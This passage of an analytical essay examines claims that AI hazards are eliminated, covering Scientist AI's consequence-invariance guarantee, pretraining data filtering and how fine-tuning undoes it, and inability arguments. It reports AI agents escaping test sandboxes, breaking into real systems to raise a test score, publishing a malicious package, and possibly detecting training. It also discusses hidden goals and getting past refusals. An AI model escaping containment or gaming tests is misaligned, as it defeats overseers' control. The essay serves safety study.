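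The scaffold could decline to answer, but that can have effects too. Depositors who are used to a daily forecast might panic if it doesn't appear one day. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where doing so is risky need a separate analysis.

The method also relies on forecasts of what would follow announcements that nobody makes. If the system always announces 10 percent, it will never generate data on what would have happened if it had announced 90 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. One suggestion in the safety argument is to create toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and add the results to the training data.

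### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider ways of shuffling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. For every such shuffle σ, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to statement y if x is true. In other words, it can't treat one future differently from another if the only difference between them is which one it would bring about.

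Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step up or down at a time. If a predictor forecasts a probability between 25 and 75 percent that the next step will be up, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter to +10, with every forecast accurate, by forecasting 75 percent whenever the counter is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above.

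The symmetry prevents this. Swapping up and down turns +5 into −5, so a predictor that forecasts a 75 percent chance of a step up at +5 must forecast a 25 percent chance at −5. If it pushes the counter towards +10 on one side, it has to push towards −10 on the other. It can still steer the counter to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

How much protection this gives outside the example depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. A bank run and a calm week differ in much more than a label, so they are not symmetric in this way. In the bank example, the scaffold's rule probably provides more of the protection than the symmetry does.

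### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The safety argument uses many conditions, some stated as formal requirements and others as assumptions about how language and training work. The main ones are these:

| Subject | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The world | At least one causal model that the system can express is correct, and the causes at work in the future are the same as in the past |
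| The data | Every record has a correct label, the records eventually reveal how the world works, and nobody has rigged them or the starting probabilities |
| Language | The Predictor understands factual statements as people intend them, and facts about the world explain the data better than a list of who said what |
| The training score | Only the posterior gets the best score, and questions about harm carry enough weight |
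| Convergence | With more computing power, the answers approach the posterior on the questions that people ask |
| The training process | No signal depends on the consequences of answers, and training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors |
| Deployment | The scaffold follows explicit, audited rules, and its guardrail would be safe enough if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly |

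Checking each answer separately doesn't establish the last condition. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 1 percent. If a thousand answers each raised the odds by the full 1 percent and their effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume safety over the whole deployment.

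The guarantee also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor may approve its use. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The Ariane engineers had a simpler version of this problem, since nobody could find the overflow from a specification that omitted the flight path.

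### What the proof establishes

Bengio and colleagues prove from these conditions that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant. They also prove that if the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, it will become vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident when the posterior is not.

Their main theorem is about imperfect predictors, since training never reaches the posterior exactly. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They sort predictors into bands with similar training scores and prove that

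chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the theorem only establishes that the chance is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

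The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" given a limit on C. The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, which is instead an informal reason to expect a small C, because training that ignores consequences has no signal favouring dangerous predictors. The claim that R is small is also informal, and nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical messages to each. If a predictor had a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving each message, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of approving all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

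But the mistakes may share a cause. If 1 percent of predictors had a misunderstanding that made them approve all 10,000 messages, such as reading emotional dependence as friendship, the chance of the Predictor approving them all would be 1 percent. Ariane 5 lost both its guidance units to a shared cause. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. They also accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score. Whether harmful errors do line up this way is the main uncertainty in the argument.

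Researchers could test the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute a small R, but a failed search would not confirm it. It is also hard to sample the score bands where a useful predictor would be, because random networks almost never predict well.

The safety argument also includes a simpler result that doesn't require C to be small. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guardrail would be safe using the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. This gives no assurance about a Predictor that has had only finite training.

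### From predictor to agent

The guarantee covers harm from goals hidden in the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between Predictors. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero plans to build such agents.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that describing Scientist AI as non-agentic had been partly a communication problem. Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents, checking each action before it takes effect. LawZero would then build its own agent. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal, then choose the best one. This agent would be goal-directed, but its goal-directedness would come from instructions that people wrote and can inspect.

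A program that searches for the best action will also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A person who submits one harmful plan will almost certainly fail, but a program that considers a million will find about 100 that pass. If one of those achieves the user's goal better than every other approved plan, the program will choose it.

Bengio recognises this danger and proposes to train the guardrail and the part that selects actions as one network. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the agent could avoid plans that the guardrail can't judge reliably. This should help with wrong answers to which the network assigns low confidence, but not with those to which it assigns high confidence. Bengio believes that the same kind of mathematics can extend the guarantee to agents. The 2026 safety argument leaves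 that extension for future work, and warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

### Objections and replies

The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether an AI can predict the world without modelling itself. This is a fair objection to the 2025 suggestion that the AI could predict as if it did not exist, because an AI that people consult is part of the world. In the 2026 version, the Predictor's model includes its own answers and their effects. That solves the problem but makes the absence of goals more important, since a system that understands how its answers influence people would be better at manipulating them if it acquired a goal.

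Goals could also emerge without being rewarded. A predictor has to represent scheming to forecast what a schemer will do, and part of the network might begin to plan for itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either appear in the Explainer's reasoning or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that a hidden process could, in principle, produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers on which safety depends. They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in training favours them, but this again depends on R and C.

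Even an honest Predictor could support a dangerous plan. In the essay's example, someone asks how to cure cancer and receives steps that include building an agent. A Predictor might correctly give that plan a 70 percent chance of success. LawZero accepts that its training "does not thereby produce a saint", since the Predictor can forecast that an action breaks a moral principle without being motivated to follow that principle. Protection comes from the guardrail, which checks only for the harms its designers have specified.

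The essay also argues that an AI that never acts can't learn what causes what, and will fall behind rivals that explore. If people who take a drug recover more often, that doesn't show that the drug cures them, because healthier people may be more likely to take it. But the Predictor could learn just as much from a randomised trial that somebody else ran. Bengio adds that the Predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative. People, or a separate agent with a guardrail, could then run it.

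This answers the point about causes better than the point about rivals. Waiting for people to run experiments takes time, and letting an agent run them goes beyond what the guarantee covers. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might even be more capable than current models because it has to reason consistently. But Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, says critics worry that current AI is advancing so fast, and so much is being spent on it, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

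### Experiments by late 2026

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* listed no results from a trained Scientist AI. Its one experimental paper tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers masked or added noise to some of a model's internal activity while the model processed a particular sentence. The models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking in training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is a useful warning about relying on tests of behavior, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

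*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tests whether current leading models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. It compares a model's direct answer with the answer implied by the probabilities it gives for the parts of the question, as in the tumour example. These models have had no Scientist AI training, so the comparison can indicate how much room there is for improvement, but not whether LawZero's method would achieve it.

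LawZero plans to experiment with training small models (under about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and with retraining more capable existing models on labelled data. The mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, because an existing model may already have absorbed goals from human text. But training a leading model from scratch costs far more than LawZero can afford, so the first powerful version may well be a retrained one without the guarantee. Bengio accepts that the mathematics probably won't apply to early versions, but thinks those versions could still improve the monitors that companies use now.

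## Dangerous knowledge removed from training data

LawZero would label its training text so that the model doesn't imitate the people who wrote it, while other developers leave dangerous instructions out of the training text. They argue that a model that never reads how to make a weapon or carry out an attack can't help anyone do it, just as a plant that stores no chlorine can't leak any.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions about dangerous material, but the model may still contain that knowledge. A user may get past the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Filtering the training data is an attempt at source removal, so if it works, a user who gets past the refusals gets a useless answer.

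The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off any separate program that screens questions and answers, and fine-tune the model however they like. The developer can't monitor what users do or recall their copies, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

### Filtering out a subject

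In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on all the text and others on text without biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured that knowledge with a fairly harmless proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related science.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for blocklisted words, such as "pathogen", and approved any document that contained fewer than two, which was more than 90 percent of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and threw out every flagged document, about one in twelve, including many harmless ones.

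Testing whether a model lacks knowledge is hard because some multiple-choice questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the second test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

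The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of the older safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

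### The price of putting it back

Resisting ten thousand training steps is a big improvement, but running that many steps takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had expected this, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They thought getting the data would be harder. The stand-in questions and documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material might take more expertise.

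Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on others. But most of the missing sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. The protection therefore depends on how hard the missing material is to find, which the model's developer may not control.

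Filtering has held up well in newer experiments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology. One filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from two medical exams and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing.

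In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting it. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold increase, but 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on.

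The figure of 100,000 tokens isn't directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about them. Neither figure is an estimate of how much training an attacker would need, because neither experiment tested whether the model could help with an actual attack.

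Developers may also want to keep the knowledge for some users, since vaccine researchers need much of the same biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to store each sensitive subject mostly in its own removable module. A company could give trusted researchers the full model and everyone else a version without the module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. This approach is safe only if the company controls who can use the module.

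### Facts and skills

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and is hard to deduce from anything else, such as a small railway's 1987 timetable. A model that has never seen the timetable can't work out when the trains left, however capable it is. Filtering is less effective when a model can deduce what was removed. For example, a model that knows how to play chess can find good replies to an opening it has never read about.

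Hacking depends more on skill than on specific facts. An attacker has to read a program's code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and write and debug another program. Programmers use the same skills to find and fix mistakes, so ordinary programming data teaches most of these skills. A model trained without any of that data would not be useful for programming.

The Chinese company Moonshot ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

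Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model got the program's code, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts removed about a sixth of the roughly 57-point gain that the new model would otherwise have made over K3.

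This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because Moonshot began filtering only when it trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro. K3 had probably already been trained on plenty of material about computer security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot's figures don't show how much of the remaining 81 percent came from that earlier material and how much from general programming skill.

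Roland and colleagues kept cybersecurity papers out of an 800-million-parameter model's training data from the start, and the model was worse at predicting such papers. But predicting a paper about an attack is very different from carrying one out. Casper and colleagues still list hacking as an open question for filtering, because attack and defence are closely connected. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters the data.

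Models can also fill gaps from data that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. In one protein experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on non-viral data, all of which a filter for dangerous subjects would have approved. The model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved enough to close 63 percent of the gap with the unfiltered model.

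Filtering seems least suited to removing a general tendency, such as writing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a scientific method but very few to write something abusive. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because they had not learned to recognise it.

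### The inability argument

Developers can use filtering to support an inability argument, which is the claim that a system could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish this from a control argument, in which the system might be able to cause the harm but safeguards prevent it. An inability argument has to hold with the safeguards off. They set out its usual steps roughly like this:

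1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or the AI could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs safer substitute tasks that an AI would have to be able to do to carry out those plans.
3. The AI fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any relevant ability the AI has.
5. The AI will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
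6. The red team is about as good at finding methods as real attackers would be.

Filtering gives a reason to expect step 3, but the developer still has to run the tests because the filter may have missed something. O'Brien and colleagues think resistance to fine-tuning is good evidence that a model lacks an ability and isn't just failing to show it.

K3.1 Pro clearly couldn't pass such a test for hacking, and Moonshot made a more modest argument. The company said it didn't want an open-weight model to extend what the most capable AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its count, an open-weight rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek already scored 85.7 percent. This is a reasonable point about how much one more model adds, but the owner of a closed model can watch for attacks and block the account responsible.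 A slightly weaker model that anyone can download may therefore still be more useful to a criminal.

### Why inability expires

The argument that filtering training data removes the hazard can stop holding when a model gains a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the removed biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, despite having learned little of this biology in training. An older safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject, made the models worse at using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

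O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a dangerous document doesn't need the model to get it. Their test can't show that the model adds anything to the document, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the passage. The reply is less convincing for a model that can explain a difficult paper, combine it with ten others and suggest why an experiment failed, because such a model could give a beginner help that the documents alone would not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that online search can supply a capability that a developer kept out of training.

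Newer models can invalidate an inability argument even without tools. Several of the 2026 studies found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered models may still be improving. In the protein experiments, the score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, and by 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered ones. An inability argument depends on what the filtered model can do, so it fails if that model becomes good enough to be dangerous, however large the gap.

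Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might also learn a subject from the few documents that filtering misses. They still expect filtering to be useful then, partly because a model that lacks knowledge has to reason its way to an answer, which gives a monitor more to read. But the developer is then relying on the monitor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts the same shift more generally. Early safety cases would rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous, and later ones would have to argue that a dangerous ability won't lead to harm.

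Clymer and colleagues recommend approving an AI for a limited period and having auditors revoke the approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. The owner of a closed model can then withdraw it or disconnect its search tool. Nobody can do that to copies of an open-weight model, so an inability argument for such a model has to hold against search tools and fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet.

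## What separates the claims that held from those that failed

Blue Plains made the strongest of the eight claims, because once the railcars of chlorine were gone, they could no longer release chlorine at the site. The other seven claims failed, held only under narrow conditions, or have not yet had a real test.

| Case | What the claim excluded | Source removal or barrier | Assumption | Residual case | Had anyone planned for it? |
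|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from chlorine to bleach | A release of stored chlorine | Source removal | Nothing else on the site can produce a chlorine cloud | Bleach mixes with acid | Partly: the Washington Aqueduct prepared for bleach's side effects |
| Ariane 5 | An overflow in the horizontal bias | Neither: engineers relied on a limit they had not calculated | The rocket gains horizontal speed slowly | A faster flight path | No: the backup ran the same software |
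| Self-driving cars | Having to choose whom to hit | Barrier (careful driving) | Other road users leave the car room to stop | A bus swerves into the car's lane | Partly: German rules and the advice to brake |
| Sealed AI | A test model reaching real systems | Barrier | The sandbox has no usable way out | An open connection, or a flaw in a permitted service | Hardly: developers had left many other safeguards off |
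| AI that only advises | Harmful action without a person's approval | Barrier (a person decides) | The person checks, and can recognise bad advice | A doctor approves a dangerous dose | Depends on the user: a hospital needs dose limits on its pumps |
| AI without goals | An AI deciding to harm people | Source removal, according to advocates | Serious harm requires a goal of the AI's own | Harm in pursuit of an assigned task | Partly: some developers train and test for it |
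| Scientist AI | A predictor choosing answers for their effects | Source removal, plus a guardrail | Training makes dangerous predictors very rare | One misunderstanding causes many errors | Partly: the guarantee doesn't yet cover agents |
| Filtered training data | A model supplying dangerous knowledge | Source removal | The model can't deduce, look up or relearn the material | A search tool or fine-tuning restores it | Not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall |

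*Clear, Compelling Arguments* ranks eliminating a hazard first, as safety engineers do, but says developers may not always be able to do so with something as complex as advanced AI. The table supports this. Data filtering and Scientist AI both try to stop the source of harm from forming during training, but a filtered model can relearn the material, and LawZero has published no results from a trained Scientist AI.

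Blue Plains could also use bleach to get the clean water it needed without the railcars. AI developers often lack such a substitute because the ability they want is the same one that makes the model dangerous. For example, a model that can find and fix flaws in software can also exploit them.

### How the risk remained

The system in Anthropic's hacking tests did not match its description, because its internet connection was open. Anthropic found that the models then broke into companies using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A better design would not have prevented this if somebody had set it up with the same open connection.

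On Ariane 5, the conditions changed while the software's limit stayed the same. The Lions inquiry board accepted that the engineers had valid technical reasons for leaving the real guidance units out of full-flight simulations, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or earlier flights on Ariane 4 had validated the units for the new rocket. Conditions also change when a hospital stops checking every dose, or when a customer connects a filtered model to a search tool.

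A safety claim can stay true while a risk moves elsewhere. Blue Plains no longer stores chlorine, but bleach manufacturers usually do. The Cruise car pulled over to avoid causing another collision and dragged the woman trapped underneath it. Both precautions may still have been justified, but a safety case that covers only the risk a precaution removes will overstate its benefit.

Exceptions that keep a system useful are harder to avoid. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because too many people would gain by ignoring it. Designers who can't give up that much make an exception. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as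 "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software, and the agents got out through the service that provided this access. An oracle's answers and a car's speed are exceptions of the same kind. Calling a system "sealed" leaves out the exception, which is the part a reviewer most needs to examine.

Believing the claim can also lead people to drop other safeguards, as both companies did in their hacking tests. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that a practice network with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the package registry's own security system limited the damage by removing the package after about an hour.

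### Chemicals, people and systems that search

Physical hazards such as chlorine act without intent. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a physical part will fail, and a second part may work when the first doesn't. But physical conditions can also trigger the same design mistake every time. Any Ariane 5 that flew the planned path with that software would have had the overflow. The inquiry board observed that software does not fail as a mechanical system does, because it is a very detailed design and already contains the fault.

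Other people are harder to predict, partly because they respond to the safety measure. Drivers move into the gap a cautious car leaves in front of it, and doctors may check less carefully as a program's advice improves. Designers can measure such behavior, as the researchers did in the simulated intensive care ward, but the result is a rate, which can't support a claim that something is impossible. Some people also attack the safety measure on purpose, such as a criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model to restore what its developer removed.

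Unlike chlorine or a careless driver, a capable AI can try one route after another. OpenAI's models used a substantial amount of computing power looking for a way onto the internet, and got there by combining several weaknesses.

This weakens a familiar argument for using several barriers. In the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, each barrier is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises the model for assuming that failures are random. If each of three barriers lets through one attempt in 100, a random, one-off event has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. But a program that can keep its place after passing each barrier needs only about 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 in total.

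Removing the source of a hazard protects against all three kinds of threat because it leaves nothing to leak, mishandle or attack. The nearest equivalent for a sealed AI is a computer with no network hardware, although people still read its output.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful elimination claim may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include that possibility in the estimate of risk:

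P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the harm, A means that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. P(X | A) and P(X | ¬A) are the chances of harm in each case. A safety report normally gives only P(X | A). If it concludes that the harm is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, and all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a sound argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of harm. There is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a flaw, and if it does, the chance of harm is 10 percent. The total is

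0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100099

or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Refining the design until a sound argument implied one in a billion would barely change the total. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues list Ariane 5 among calculation errors, but it was at least as much an error in the model, which did not include the rocket's new flight path.

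The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The eight cases in the table can't be used to estimate the rate, since several are well known only because something went wrong.

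A longer argument also has more places to go wrong. In 1999, physicists estimated the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. They used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

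Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would be here to notice if one had destroyed the planet. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the chance of harm if the argument is flawed.

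For AI, the chance that a safety argument contains a flaw and the chance that a flaw leads to harm are uncertain, and both may be high. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That difficulty makes a flaw more likely, and a model that searches for gaps makes it more likely that a flaw leads to harm.

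### The objection that doubt never ends

The formula doesn't rule out every action, even though no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but nobody knows of any way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This cancellation seldom applies to elimination claims, because they usually concern hazards with a known way of causing harm.

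Doubt about an argument doesn't always raise a probability estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery with a billion players. The draw may be rigged, but if there is no reason to think it favours Bob, his chance of winning is still one in a billion. According to the essay, an argument that deserves 99 percent trust can also reduce an estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. In the worked example, the risk falls from 10 percent to about one in a thousand, no matter how small the figure in the report is.

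The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a related argument about the far future, in which people assign a 1 percent chance to an unlikely claim and then point to the enormous stakes. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) gives the comic counterexample of a future in which everyone must listen to endless Christmas carols. Anyone can invent such scenarios, and Thorstad thinks we should give each a tiny probability until somebody provides evidence for it. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that people sensibly insure against fires they don't expect.

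Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, and it applies to the 1 percent and 10 percent figures in the worked example. A critic who doubts an elimination claim should be able to explain where such figures come from. In the case of sealed AI, the critic can now cite models that broke into real systems when isolation failed, but has much less evidence to cite for a threat that nobody can describe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the version of the objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which a threatened harm, however unlikely, would justify any precaution if it were large enough. It answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even one in a thousand isn't tiny if many people could die. The stakes still matter, and Ord and colleagues accept that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire would not justify this kind of analysis.

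Engineers also need to know when to stop looking for doubts. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, which roughly means that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. A reviewer can then set aside doubts that are merely imaginable, though a flaw is still possible.

### What independent arguments and safeguards add

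A second argument lowers the chance that every argument for a claim is flawed. In the worked example, suppose a separate argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 90,000. But if they share a premise that has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, the total risk is still about one in 2,000.

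Before the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva began operating, the physicists Giddings and Mangano addressed the fear that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. They used three arguments, with each later argument covering the case in which the earlier ones fail. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If it lost its charge, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

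Ord and colleagues thought the combined argument was much stronger than any one of its parts, but still wanted an explicit estimate of the chance that it was flawed. They suggested having other people repeat the calculations and a separate team of critics challenge the assessment. However, people working independently can still miss the same errors. Physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and were still overconfident about how accurate their measurements were.

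Extra safeguards reduce the other uncertain figure, the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. A barrier that stops 90% of such harm would cut the total in the worked example from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the flaw is, but the barrier must still work if the original claim is false.

Safeguards also need to fail in different circumstances from one another, unlike the two guidance units on Ariane 5. Dung and Mai analysed seven methods for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. They therefore suggest that researchers should often favour a method that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable.

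The AI companies have begun to rely on more than one layer of protection. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes combining sandboxes with alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### When an elimination claim is sound

The cases suggest six conditions:

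1. The source of the harm is absent, or the system lacks the means to cause it, and an outsider can confirm this. At Blue Plains, a visitor could look at the railway siding.
2. The claim names a particular harm and covers every known route to it. Blue Plains could rule out a release from a chlorine railcar, but not a chlorine cloud from bleach and acid.
3. The claim states its limits and lapses when they no longer hold. Ariane 4's flight path kept the horizontal bias small, and Ariane 5's did not.
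4. The system in use matches the design, including any exception that makes it useful. Anthropic's test environment had a connection that was not in the design, while OpenAI's had a permitted service with unknown flaws.
5. The claim doesn't depend on people whom the designer can't control. Careful driving can't rule out a bus that swerves on a bridge, and an adviser's safety depends on whether the doctor checks.
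6. If the system can search for routes, the claim depends on what it can't do, even when it tries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a better test score, and that was reason enough to look for a way out.

A claim that meets these conditions can justify dropping a plan for the harm it covers, such as a burst chlorine railcar on the siding at Blue Plains, but not plans for other harms.

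## How a reviewer can test such a claim

A reviewer usually starts with one sentence from the designer, such as "the tank can't overflow" or "the model can't reach the internet". Seven steps, taken in order, will find most of what could be wrong with it:

1. Restate the claim so precisely that a test could prove it false.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold.
3. Check the system as people built it and use it.
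4. Search for defeaters.
5. Suppose the event happens anyway, and trace what follows.
6. Look for risk that the design has moved elsewhere.
7. Write down what would reopen the claim.

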